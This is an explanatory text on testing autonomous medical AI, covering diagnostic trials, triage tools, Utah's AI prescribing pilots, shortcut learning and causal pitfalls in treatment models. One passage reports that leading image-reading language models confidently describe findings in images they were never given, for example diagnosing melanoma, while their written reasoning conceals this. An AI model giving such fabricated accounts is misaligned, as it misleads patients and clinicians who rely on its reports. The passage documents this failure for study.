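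### Testing a system against a better examination

IDx-DR, which Digital Diagnostics now sells as LumineticsCore, looks for diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage that can blind people with diabetes. In 2018 it became the first system in any field of medicine that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised to make a diagnosis without a clinician interpreting the images. Staff at a primary care clinic photograph both eyes, and the software reports whether the patient has more than mild disease and should see an eye specialist.

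*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports much of the evidence for IDx-DR. Abràmoff founded the company that makes the system, but the trial's design left the developers little room to bias the results in its favour. They locked the software before the study began. Ten primary care sites enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy, and the clinics' own staff took the pictures after four hours of training. Specialist photographers then took wider, three-dimensional pictures of the same eyes, along with a scan that shows the retina in cross-section. Experts at a reading centre in Wisconsin graded these without relying on the software's photographs, so the trial compared IDx-DR's results with gradings based on much better images than the software had.

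Both methods gave usable results for 819 people. The software flagged 173 of the 198 who had more than mild disease and cleared 556 of the 621 who did not. After statistical adjustment, its sensitivity was 87.2% and its specificity 90.7%, above the targets of 85% and 82.5% that the researchers had discussed with the FDA. It flagged all 16 people with the most advanced form of retinopathy.

Sensitivity only narrowly exceeded the target, and its confidence interval ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true figure could be below the target. Forty people lacked a completed grading from the reading centre. If the software had been wrong about all of them, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%. Abràmoff and colleagues point out that this result would still have ruled out the level of performance they had defined in advance as inferior.

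An almost identical version of the software had reached a sensitivity of 97% in the laboratory. Part of the drop came from worse photographs, because clinic staff are not professional photographers. The standard of comparison had also changed. In the laboratory, experts graded the same flat photographs that the software read, so a swelling in the retina that neither detected did not count as a miss. In the trial, the experts could see more than the software's photographs showed. A laboratory score can therefore look excellent because the experts miss the same signs of disease as the software.

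Whether a sensitivity of 87% is good enough depends on what would happen without the system. In earlier studies, ophthalmologists doing ordinary eye exams had sensitivities of 33%, 34% and 73% against the same grading scale. Fewer than half of people with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as they should. A system that misses 13% of cases could therefore still find many more than current practice does. This comparison relies on separate studies of different patients, though, so it is weaker evidence than the trial's own results.

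The trial also did not measure whether patients kept their sight. It showed that the software's results were usually right, and other research had already shown that finding retinopathy early saves vision. It is reasonable to infer from these findings that the software can help save vision, since the disease has a well-established treatment, provided that patients see a specialist when the software refers them.

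### An explanation built into the design

Developers can partly inspect how IDx-DR reaches its results. Eye doctors have known for over a century which lesions to look for in retinopathy, including tiny bulges in the blood vessels, bleeding and fatty deposits. The developers built separate detectors for these lesions and trained them on more than a million small patches of retinal images. Another algorithm combines the detectors' outputs into a result for the patient. When the software wrongly flags somebody, a developer can look at which detectors responded.

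In the trial, the software was more likely to clear healthy people if they were over 65. Abràmoff and colleagues think this is because younger people often have a shinier membrane over the retina, which the software can mistake for fatty deposits. This explanation of the software's error gives the developers something to fix.

This explanation is only partial. Most of the detectors are themselves neural networks, and the step that combines their outputs was also learned from data. The lesions are signs of retinopathy, so listing them describes the damage but does not identify its cause. The trial measured only the final result, so a single network with no separate detectors would have passed with the same figures.

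Abràmoff and colleagues argue that building the system around known lesions makes it less sensitive to small changes in the image and less likely to be racially biased. They found no significant effect of race or sex on its accuracy. This is encouraging, but the trial included only 198 patients with the disease, so it could easily have missed a modest difference.

### The same test where disease is rarer

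As with the dialysis model, the share of IDx-DR's alarms that are correct depends on how common the disease is. Suppose a clinic screens 10,000 people with a test that has 87% sensitivity and 91% specificity, close to IDx-DR's figures.

| | 10% have the disease | 2% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 1,000 | 200 |
| Correct alarms | 870 | 174 |
| Missed cases | 130 | 26 |
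| False alarms | 810 | 882 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 52% | 16% |
| Share of all-clears that are right | 98.4% | 99.7% |

In the trial, about 24% of people had the disease, partly because the researchers had recruited extra patients at higher risk, and 73% of the alarms were right. If only 2% had the disease, five out of six alarms from the same software would be false. Because the software would be unchanged, no one could predict the difference from an explanation of how it works.

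With IDx-DR, a false alarm sends someone to an eye specialist, who will find little wrong and give no treatment. The 882 false alarms would waste appointments and worry people, but the 26 missed cases matter more for safety. If the software started treatment by itself, the false alarms would be a safety problem too. Accuracy that is good enough for automatic referral may therefore not be good enough for automatic treatment.

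The last row of the table can also mislead, because a test's all-clears become more reliable as a disease becomes rarer, even though the test is no better at finding the disease. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (2026), a review of 11 studies by Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, includes two that show how large this effect can be. In the first, software read 1.3 million X-rays from visa screening centres in the United Arab Emirates, where about 1.5% of people had an abnormality. Its sensitivity was 96.2%, and only about one in 1,250 of its all-clears was wrong. The second tested a different program, ChestLink, on Danish hospital patients, 72% of whom had abnormal X-rays. ChestLink's sensitivity was higher, at 99.1%, yet about one in 13 of its all-clears was wrong.

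### Clearing people without a second opinion

DERM, a British program made by Skin Analytics, is fully automated only for some results. When a family doctor urgently refers a patient with possible skin cancer, staff photograph the lesion with a smartphone and a magnifying lens. If DERM labels it benign, the patient can leave the urgent pathway without any clinician looking at the picture, and receives advice on what to do if anything changes. If DERM suspects cancer or a precancerous growth, a dermatologist reviews the case.

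NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025), guidance from the body that advises the National Health Service (NHS) on new treatments, allows hospitals to use DERM for three years while the company collects more evidence. In the company's NHS data, DERM on its own caught 97% of cancers and 95% of melanomas, the most dangerous of the common skin cancers. The data covered 85,955 lesions, but only 27,747 had both been assessed by a recent version of DERM and had a final outcome that could be used to calculate the share of cancers caught.

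One study compared DERM with dermatologists working from photographs. DERM caught 94.0% of cancers (confidence interval 84.7% to 98.1%) and the dermatologists caught 97.0% (88.7% to 99.5%). NICE concluded that there was no evidence that DERM was less sensitive, but noted that the study had not tested whether the two were equivalent. The intervals are so wide that DERM could be as good as the dermatologists or could miss several times as many cancers.

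Publicity for DERM has used a more flattering measure, the negative predictive value. Philpott's *NHS report touts effectiveness of Skin Analytics’ DERM AI melanoma tool* (2024) gives it as 99.8%, compared with 98.9% for dermatologists who saw patients in person. But only about 6% of urgent skin referrals turn out to be cancer, so a program that labelled every lesion harmless would have a negative predictive value of 94%. The comparison with dermatologists is fair only if both groups of lesions assessed had about the same proportion of cancers.

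NICE's assessors estimated that, if DERM's sensitivity is 95%, having a person check the lesions it clears would raise sensitivity to about 98%. Out of 1,000 urgent referrals, 60 would have cancer. DERM alone would miss three of these, and DERM with a reviewer would miss about one. At two hospital trusts, DERM's specificity was a little over 70%, and reviewers overturned 40% to 50% of its discharges. At these rates, a reviewer would check about 660 discharges among the 1,000 referrals and reverse 260 to 330 of them to find two more cancers. The company charges £17 for a second opinion, so the reviews would cost about £11,000, not including the extra appointments.

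Nearly all of the discharged cases that the reviewer reverses in this calculation would be benign, so the many reversals would mostly reflect the reviewer's caution and would not show that DERM is unreliable. People can reasonably disagree about whether finding two cancers justifies 300 extra appointments, especially when patients with painful skin conditions are waiting for the same dermatologists. They need good estimates to decide, and the current ones are still uncertain. In another study, DERM's specificity was only 45.0%, compared with 77.4% for dermatologists who saw patients in person.

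ChestLink, the program in the Danish study, takes a more cautious approach: it reports a chest X-ray as normal only when its confidence is very high, and leaves the rest to radiologists. The Lithuanian company Oxipit developed it, and Sectra (2026), which has since bought Oxipit, says the program has a European safety certificate for this use. In the Danish study, it cleared only 130 of 1,529 patients (8.5%). It was correct for 120 of them, or 28% of the patients with normal X-rays.

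According to Diagnostic Imaging's *Autonomous AI Shows Nearly 27 Percent Higher Sensitivity than Radiology Reports*, ChestLink also found far more of the abnormal X-rays than the radiologists' original reports had. This comparison makes ChestLink look better than it is, because it could pass every doubtful case to someone else, while the radiologists had to reach a conclusion on all of them. The radiologists may also have left old, harmless changes out of their reports that the researchers counted as abnormalities.

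A larger British study compared ChestLink with 82,761 existing reports. AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting* says that ChestLink cleared 9,821 X-rays, equal to about 26.5% of those that clinicians had called normal. It classified 426 X-rays as normal that clinicians had reported as abnormal, and the researchers judged 15 of these disagreements clinically significant. They used a language-processing program to sort the old reports into normal and abnormal, so the study measured agreement with what clinicians had written, and a tumour that both the clinician and ChestLink missed would have counted as a success.

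All of these ChestLink studies used old X-rays. Only two of the 11 studies in the review by Vasilev and colleagues followed new patients as they arrived, yet the reviewers conclude that such systems are ready for clinical use. The best results in the review come from their own study in Russia, which reports 290 missed abnormalities and no false alarms among 575,549 X-rays. Most of the other studies with high sensitivity reported specificities between 28% and 79%. Better software, healthier patients or a different way of deciding what counted as abnormal could explain such a large gap, and it would be wise to find out which before relying on the Russian result elsewhere.

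RSNA's *AI Accurately Identifies Normal and Abnormal Chest X-Rays* reports that the Danish study's researchers suggested a more careful next step, in which hospitals would use ChestLink on new patients while radiologists continued to read every X-ray it cleared. This would save no labour at first, but it would let radiologists find and correct the software's mistakes.

### Prescriptions in Utah

Utah now lets software prescribe, which goes further than letting it clear healthy people. The state's first pilot, run by the company Doctronic, used AI to renew prescriptions that doctors had written. A renewal is a fairly small decision because a doctor has already made the diagnosis and chosen the drug, so the software mainly has to detect whether something has changed. The state's medical licensing board still protested that nobody had consulted it and that the pilot put residents at risk. HealthDay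 reports that Utah kept the programme but removed two drugs from its list.

UpDoc, an FDA-cleared system for adjusting medication, is another case of what Liu and Liu call bounded delegated action. The software can change a patient's treatment, but only within a plan and limits that a clinician has set. This makes one part of its safety easy to check. If the plan specifies the dose for a given reading, a computer can confirm that the software followed it, much as Lean confirms a proof. The computer can't confirm that the plan suits the patient, which is a medical question.

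Software has a larger role in the acne pilot, which Nolla Health began on 5 October 2026, because the prescriptions are new. Patients photograph their faces and answer questions about their health. The app grades the acne, picks a treatment and sends the prescription to a pharmacy. The pilot is open only to adults with mild to moderate acne, and Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah* lists pregnancy and a weakened immune system among the grounds for exclusion. If the app's confidence is too low, it refers the patient to a doctor, according to KDXU's *Utah First to Launch Acne A.I. Prescriptions*.

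Human review is supposed to decrease in stages. For the first 100 patients, a doctor reviews and approves each prescription before it goes out. This is level A2 on Liu and Liu's scale, so the pilot did not start as full automation. For about the next 400 patients, the app sends prescriptions on its own and a doctor reviews them afterwards, which is level A3. After that, doctors check only a sample. HealthDay says they will review at least 10% of prescriptions once a month, while KDXU describes a weekly sample. Public sources don't make clear which stage the pilot has reached, so only the first stage of review is certain to have applied.

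Nolla must report harmful effects to the state within 24 hours, as well as how often its reviewing doctors agree with the app. High agreement would be reassuring, but less so in the first stage, when the doctor sees the app's choice before making up her own mind and may be inclined to accept it. In a better test, she would choose a treatment based on the photographs and medical history before seeing the app's answer.

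Acne is a sensible place to try this because the treatments rarely do serious harm and patients can see whether their skin is improving. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* says the app checks on patients every week and refers those who aren't improving to a clinician. By contrast, a wrongly cleared melanoma may go unnoticed for months, becoming harder to treat.

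### How much can a clean record prove?

Suppose the doctors find no serious error in Nolla's first 100 prescriptions. The app might still make serious errors fairly often and have been lucky. If the true error rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no errors in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually ask how high p could be before a clean record became very unlikely, with a probability below 5%. Solving

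(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the rule of three.

After 100 cases without a serious error, the true rate of serious errors could still be about 3%. After 500, the number of patients in Nolla's first two stages combined, it could be about 0.6%, or six serious errors for every 1,000 patients. That rate may be acceptable if the worst likely outcome is peeling skin, but it would be alarming for a drug that can cause fatal bleeding. To show that serious errors happen less than once in 10,000 cases, reviewers would need about 30,000 cases in a row without one.

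Nolla's chief medical adviser told KSL that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases before the launch. If none of them contained a serious error, the rule of three would give an upper limit of 0.03% for the rate of serious errors. But he didn't say how many errors the company found. The tested cases would also have to resemble those of the patients who now use the app, including patients who take their photographs in poor light.

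The rule also assumes that reviewers notice every serious error. If they notice only half, the limits double, to 6% after 100 cases and 1.2% after 500.

Spot checks can also take months to find a rare fault. Suppose the app is issuing 1,000 prescriptions a month when an update introduces a fault that makes one in 200 of them harmful. A doctor who reviews a random 10% each month will look at 100 prescriptions and has a 61% chance of seeing no harmful ones. It would take about six months to have a 95% chance of finding even one, and about 30 patients would have received a harmful prescription by then. Reports from patients might expose the fault sooner. Nolla could also have doctors review every case just after an update, when new faults are most likely.

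### What testing takes for granted

These methods work best when the system's task is narrow. IDx-DR looks for one disease, so the researchers could decide in advance what counted as a right answer. A program that gives advice about any symptom would be much harder to test. But a narrow system may miss other conditions. In the IDx-DR trial, 11 people had an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, and the software did not flag six of them. It wasn't required to, but an eye doctor examining the same patients would probably have mentioned it. DERM recognises only six kinds of benign lesion and two kinds of precancerous lesion. Experts told NICE that a patient with an inflammatory skin condition might therefore leave the urgent pathway without a diagnosis and have to wait again.

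Testing also needs a reliable way to establish the right answer. This is difficult for chest X-rays because doctors have no agreed definition of normal, as Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) explain in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*. Changes that are unremarkable in an elderly patient with chronic lung disease could be worrying in a young adult. In a Finnish study of ChestLink that Oxipit describes, the original reports classed 4,451 X-rays as normal, but a group of readers who reviewed the images again settled on 4,644. Experts can also miss what better equipment detects. Of the 19 people in the IDx-DR trial whose scans showed swelling at the centre of the retina, the reading centre's experts had spotted only six from photographs. A study that used those photographs alone would have counted the other 13 as free of this swelling.

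Once a system is in use, hospitals need a way to find its errors. They usually find mistakes in X-ray reports when a second radiologist disagrees with the first. Nash and colleagues point out that this method fails if no radiologist does the first reading. They propose that radiologists read a random sample of the X-rays the software has cleared. They do not expect hospitals to learn enough from reports of harm, because staff report few of the problems they have with medical devices. Britain has not had to solve this yet, because its radiation rules require a person to sign off each report.

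Random re-reading has to cover enough X-rays to find rare errors. In the British study, about 0.15% of ChestLink's all-clears involved a clinically significant disagreement. By the rule of three, a hospital would have to re-read about 2,000 cleared X-rays to have a 95% chance of finding at least one such case. It would need to re-read many more to tell whether the rate had doubled. A small hospital could not re-read that many alone, but a national programme could by pooling results across hospitals.

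Finally, the patients have to resemble those in the tests. DERM's studies included very few people with dark skin. One had no Black participants, and in another they made up 1%. The company's later data showed no missed cancers among people with black or brown skin, but NICE thought the numbers too small and asked for a clinician to review these patients. Skin Analytics' *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care* says that this affects only about 2% to 4% of patients, so the precaution requires few extra reviews. A hospital can therefore automate a decision for only those patients on whom it has good evidence.

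Even a model that never changes can become less accurate as hospitals buy new scanners, admit different patients or revise their definition of a disease. Nash and colleagues therefore want continuous monitoring for separate groups of patients, since a good overall average can hide a decline in one group. But monitoring can detect a decline only after some patients have received wrong results. It would be better to know beforehand which changes would make the model less accurate. That depends on which features it uses, including any shortcuts that happened to work in the hospitals where the developers tested it.

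## What can go wrong when an accurate model relies on the wrong features?

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but has no medical connection to it. Models learn shortcuts because training only adjusts them to match the recorded answers. If every X-ray of a patient with pneumonia, and no others, had a red sticker on it, a model could get a perfect score by finding the stickers, and nothing in its training would direct it to the lungs.

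Shortcuts often come from a confounder, something that affects both the image and the diagnosis. A hospital that takes very sick patients sees more pneumonia than an outpatient clinic, and it also has its own scanners. The marks those scanners leave on images then predict pneumonia, even though the scanners don't cause it. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) gives hospital markings, image resolution and demographic traits as examples of features that models may use this way.

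Images contain so much incidental information that a model can seem to predict almost anything from them. Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability* describes an experiment at Dartmouth Health, where researchers trained networks to predict from knee X-rays whether patients often drank beer or ate refried beans. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so it is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. The networks reached 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans, presumably by using other differences between the images that correlate with diet.

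### A model that only recognises a scanner

Suppose a developer collects 1,000 chest X-rays from each of two hospitals. In Hospital A, 40% of the patients have pneumonia, compared with 2% in Hospital B. The model learns only to recognise Hospital A's scanner and flags every X-ray from that scanner as pneumonia.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with pneumonia | 400 | 20 | 420 |
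| Of these, flagged | 400 | 0 | 400 |
| Patients without pneumonia | 600 | 980 | 1,580 |
| Of these, cleared | 0 | 980 | 980 |
| Sensitivity | 100% | 0% | 95% |
| Specificity | 0% | 100% | 62% |

The model cannot distinguish ill from healthy patients within either hospital, where its AUC is 0.5. With the two hospitals combined, its AUC is 0.79, and its sensitivity of 95% and specificity of 62% might look acceptable for screening X-rays before a radiologist sees them.

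Testing the model on X-rays held out from training doesn't catch this shortcut. These images come from the same two hospitals in the same proportions, so the scanner used predicts pneumonia just as well in them. Holding out more images would only give a more precise estimate of the same misleading accuracy.

The model fails once the scanner is no longer correlated with the disease. If Hospital A replaces its scanner with one the model doesn't recognise, the model will classify every patient as free of pneumonia and miss 400 cases in every 1,000 patients. If Hospital B buys the old scanner, the model will flag all 1,000 of its patients, 980 of them wrongly. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) includes this kind of failure in its definition of shortcut learning, in which the model fails when the cue disappears, reverses or no longer holds in a new place.

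Even an improvement in image quality can cause a model that relies on the wrong features to fail. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) describes a factory-inspection model that relied partly on very fine detail in the background of photographs. Switching to a better resizing method, which smoothed away that detail, raised the share of defects the model missed from 4% to 26%. The same could happen to a medical model when a hospital upgrades its imaging software.

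### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

The invented example simplifies a real study. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The recorded rate of pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. Mount Sinai had many patients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. Its X-rays were also labelled more loosely, and counted as positive if the radiologist had mentioned pneumonia as a possibility.

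A model trained on X-rays from both Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on held-out X-rays from the two combined, but 0.805 within Mount Sinai alone and 0.733 within the NIH alone. Zech and colleagues found that ranking patients by hospital, without looking at the X-rays, gave an AUC of 0.861. This is because in roughly three-quarters of all possible pairs of one ill and one healthy patient, the ill one was at Mount Sinai and the healthy one at the NIH, so recognising the hospital was enough to rank those pairs correctly.

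In Indiana the model scored 0.815, down from 0.931 on held-out data. The shortcut had clearly inflated the held-out score, which was far higher than the model could achieve elsewhere. The fall doesn't prove that the shortcut made the model itself worse, because the combined model did at least as well in Indiana as models trained on Mount Sinai or the NIH alone, which scored 0.756 and 0.725. Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the scores there all have a wide margin of error.

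To confirm the cause, Zech and colleagues built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, that differed only in where the pneumonia cases came from. With a pneumonia rate of 5% at both hospitals, the model scored 0.739 on held-out X-rays from those hospitals and 0.732 on X-rays from Indiana. With rates of 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, it scored 0.899 on the held-out X-rays and 0.641 on those from Indiana. As the hospital became a more reliable predictor of pneumonia, the model's score rose at the two training hospitals and fell in Indiana.

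Another network, trained only to identify the hospital, was right for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH. Heat maps of this network highlighted a metal token that technicians place beside the patient to mark left or right. But most regions of an image were each enough to identify the hospital, so cropping out the token would not have removed the shortcut. The evidence that the pneumonia model used the hospital as a shortcut comes from the tests, because these heat maps only explain the network that identifies hospitals.

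Training a model for one hospital doesn't necessarily avoid the problem. A network could tell Mount Sinai's ward X-rays from its emergency department X-rays without error, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%), so a model could use the department to help predict pneumonia. The researchers learned how the network could tell the departments apart only when they looked through the images themselves. The departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were in inverted colours.

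### COVID-19 and the marker in the corner

Early in the pandemic, several groups announced models that could detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays. They typically took positive images from one collection and negative images from another, so any difference between the collections predicted the disease perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt models of this kind, using positive images from scientific papers' figures and other online sources, and negative images from the NIH.

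The models did well on held-out images but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. Training on the Spanish X-rays and testing on the original collection produced a similar drop, even though the Spanish images all came from one region. Simpler models had the same problem, including a logistic regression on features extracted by a neural network.

To find the cause, DeGrave and colleagues used heat maps, which sometimes highlighted the lungs but often highlighted left-right markers, arrows and the edges of the image. They also trained networks to redraw negative X-rays to look like positive ones. These networks changed the lungs in ways a radiologist would expect, but they also changed the markers and the borders.

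Finally, the researchers swapped the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. The model's odds of COVID-19 rose about a million-fold for the negative image and fell by a factor of almost 300 for the positive one. Few or none of 1,000 random patches of the same size had as large an effect. The swap was an intervention in Pearl's sense, and it gave a causal explanation of the model's output because changing the marker changed the result while the patient's lungs stayed the same.

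According to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, the team first saw the drop on outside data, then used explanation methods to find the reason. External validation alone would have missed at least one shortcut, because COVID-19 patients were positioned differently from the others in a similar way in both collections, so the shortcut still worked on the outside data. DeGrave and colleagues therefore suspect that some of the model's remaining performance on that data was also spurious.

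### Shortcuts in newer models

Many developers now adapt a foundation model, a general model trained on huge collections of images, to particular tasks. A shortcut in a foundation model can pass into every diagnostic tool built on it. *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* (2025) compared five such models on tissue slides from several scanners. Most models grouped the images by scanner instead of by specimen. One model appeared free of the problem on a two-dimensional plot, but measurements showed that it also benefited from a correction.

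*Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* points out that a model can contain information about the scanner without using it to make a diagnosis. *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* (2026) reports that a network's features can show where a brain scan came from before any pretraining. Removing all traces of the hospital could also do harm, because hospitals differ in how ill their patients are as well as in their equipment.

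Some shortcuts come from treatment. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest drain, which is much easier to see on an X-ray than the collapse. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier network with an AUC of 0.940 on X-rays with drains and 0.770 on those without. A model like this does worse on patients who haven't been treated yet and still need the diagnosis.

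Pedersen and colleagues looked for the same fault in MedCLIP, which learned from X-rays and text. They found a much smaller gap (0.840 with drains and 0.812 without) and signs inside the network that drains affected its confidence. Their evidence is only suggestive, because some drain labels were wrong. When they inspected five X-rays labelled as having no drain, three had one.

General-purpose AI models that read both images and text can answer many questions about images correctly without the images. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave leading models of late 2025 questions about images without attaching the images. Across six benchmarks, three of them medical, the models kept 70–80% of the accuracy they had with the images. Guessing accounts for some of this, since a random choice among five options is right 20% of the time. But a small text-only model, trained on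 the questions and answers from a chest X-ray benchmark, beat both the leading models and radiologists on that benchmark without access to the X-rays. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) likewise concludes that accuracy on such benchmarks overstates how well models interpret images.

Removing the images exposed the problem. The models' written reasoning gave no hint of it, because the findings they described in nonexistent images read just like descriptions of real ones. Asadi and colleagues claim only that the benchmarks often can't show whether a model used the image, not that models ignore the images they are given.

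When the researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose missing images, heart attack and melanoma were among its most common answers. In a fully automated service, a photograph that failed to upload could therefore lead to a diagnosis of melanoma. A simple check that the image had arrived would prevent this particular mistake.

### Would wider testing have been enough?

A defender of black boxes can fairly reply that testing exposed most of these faults. Zech and colleagues found the problem with their pneumonia model by scoring it separately at each hospital, without needing an explanation of the model. DeGrave and colleagues saw performance collapse before they made a heat map, and Asadi and colleagues exposed the fault simply by leaving out the images. External validation also works when nobody has guessed what the shortcut is. If developers test a model at twenty hospitals with different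 scanners, a scanner shortcut should lower its scores at some of them.

Many tests are useful only to someone who already suspects the fault. Kauffmann and colleagues trained a COVID-19 classifier on top of PubMedCLIP, a medical foundation model. Its accuracy, averaged over patients with and without the disease, was 88.6%. It classified every NIH image correctly, but among images from the online collection it wrongly flagged 40% of the patients without COVID-19. Anyone who didn't know which images came from which source could have missed this. An explanation method that works without source labels showed that PubMedCLIP treated pairs of COVID-19 X-rays as similar because both had writing on them.

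Reliance on chest drains is even harder to detect, because hospitals everywhere use them and a model that relies on them may do well at all twenty hospitals. Somebody has to think of drains and then label them before the problem can be measured. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes purpose-built tests for differences in sharpness and contrast between positive and negative X-rays. The tests found both in a popular public COVID-19 collection and neither in three collections that medical professionals had curated. A clean result rules out differences in sharpness and contrast, but the tests don't check for drains.

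Explanations often have the same weakness. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained models to use shortcuts, for example by adding a hospital tag to the hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty. They compared explanations of these models with explanations of normal ones. Heat maps could reveal that a model relied on the tag when the image contained it, but the explanations gave no clear warning when the auditor had only images without the tag. Some heat maps also highlighted the tag when the model didn't use it.

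Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to judge whether a model that identified dog breeds was fit for use. None of the explanation methods helped people who had not been told about a possible shortcut. Only one method helped those who had been told, and only when the shortcut was visible. That method measures how strongly a model responds to a concept that the user names in advance. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion and argues that some post hoc methods may reveal unknown shortcuts. The success with PubMedCLIP only weakly supports that view, because DeGrave and colleagues had already reported the writing on images from the same online collection.

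Reliance on the wrong features is easier to notice in interpretable models, at least when their inputs are named variables rather than pixels. A doctor can read through a dozen variables and notice a problem she hadn't suspected. Developers discovered in this way that a model was treating asthma as protection against dying of pneumonia.

The defender can also propose a better test for reliance on drains, which is a trial in an emergency department with patients who have not yet been treated. Few of them would have drains, so the trial would expose the shortcut even if nobody had thought of it. But such a trial is expensive and comes late, and a developer who already knew about the shortcut could fix the model before the trial.

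Testing also doesn't show why a model fails. *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues, 2024) reports a COVID-19 model with an AUC of 0.76 on one set of patients and 0.67 on another set from the same institution, collected over an overlapping but longer period. A shortcut could explain the difference, but so could a change in the patients or the disease. A hospital that knew the model relied on a scanner's markings could retest it before using a new scanner.

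The most convincing audit is therefore the sequence that DeGrave and colleagues followed. They used external validation to show that something was wrong, explanations to suggest what it was, and altered images to confirm it. Covering parts of an image is another way to confirm it, since a model that still detects lung disease with the lungs hidden must be using something else. This doesn't always work. *Mask of truth* (2024) found strong evidence of shortcuts in chest X-rays this way, but the performance figures for glaucoma detection did not reveal any.

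### Auditing a model and explaining each result

Developers can run such an audit before using a system on patients, even if the system is fully automated. This means they can use methods far too slow for routine care. For example, each of the networks that DeGrave and colleagues used to redraw X-rays took about a week to train.

When every result comes with a heat map, a clinician is expected to detect a faulty model from one patient at a time. Some heat maps of the COVID-19 models highlighted the lungs, so a doctor who saw one of them would have had no reason to doubt the result, even though the model owed most of its performance to shortcuts. An auditor with a thousand heat maps can count how often they highlight the markers, and can repeat the count whenever the model or the scanners change.

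An audit may also help developers repair the model. Kauffmann and colleagues tried removing the parts of a general image model that responded most to text. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) looks for the components of a chest X-ray model that respond to annotations, and notes that researchers understand how shortcuts affect a model's behaviour much better than they understand the mechanisms inside the network.

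Some checks should run on every result, but a person doesn't need to read each one. Asadi and colleagues describe a system for heart images that compares a model's answers with and without the image. If the answer stays the same when the image is missing, the image probably didn't contribute to it. Together with checks between different kinds of data, this comparison stopped the system from describing images it had never received, without reducing its diagnostic accuracy. An automated service could run the same comparison for each patient and refer suspicious cases to a doctor.

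## When does a treatment decision need causal knowledge?

A model can be free of shortcuts and accurate at every hospital that tests it, and still lead to the wrong treatment. Medical records show what happened to patients under the care they received, so a prediction may no longer apply if a hospital uses it to change that care. The best-known example is the pneumonia model that predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma.

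### Pneumonia and asthma

In the mid-1990s, researchers tested whether machine learning could predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that high-risk patients could be admitted and the rest treated at home. Home treatment is cheaper and, for low-risk patients, safer. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou et al., 2015) describes the project. The most accurate models were neural networks, which reached an AUC of 0.86 on one set of patients, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a standard method that adds up weighted inputs.

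The researchers also tried a less accurate system that expressed what it learned as readable rules. One rule was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying than other patients. This was true in the records because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, which worked so well that their death rate was below average. Without hospital care, their risk would have been much higher.

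Suppose that 5% of asthma patients with pneumonia die under intensive care, and that 20% would die under ordinary care at home. If hospitals have always given them intensive care, a model learns that

P(death | asthma) = 0.05.

But a hospital deciding whether to send them home needs to know that

P(death | do(ordinary care), asthma) = 0.20,

where "do", in Pearl's notation, means that the hospital sets the type of care. If software automatically sends home everyone with a predicted risk below 8%, it will send home all the asthma patients. Out of 1,000 of them, 200 will die instead of 50.

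No test on past records would reveal this mistake. The asthma patients in the test set also had intensive care, so about 5% of them died, just as the model predicted. Records from other hospitals would show the same pattern if doctors there treated asthma patients the same way. A search for shortcuts wouldn't help either, because asthma, unlike a scanner's markings, affects how dangerous pneumonia is. *From Static Risk to Dynamic Trajectories*, a 2026 review, warns more generally that models of how a disease develops can forecast well under existing care "yet still fail as decision engines".

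The researchers knew several ways to correct how the neural network handled asthma, but they decided not to use it on patients because they couldn't tell what else it had learned. For example, if pregnant women with pneumonia also received especially aggressive care, the network might recommend sending them home. They chose logistic regression instead. It had learned the same pattern about asthma, but they could see the weight and change it.

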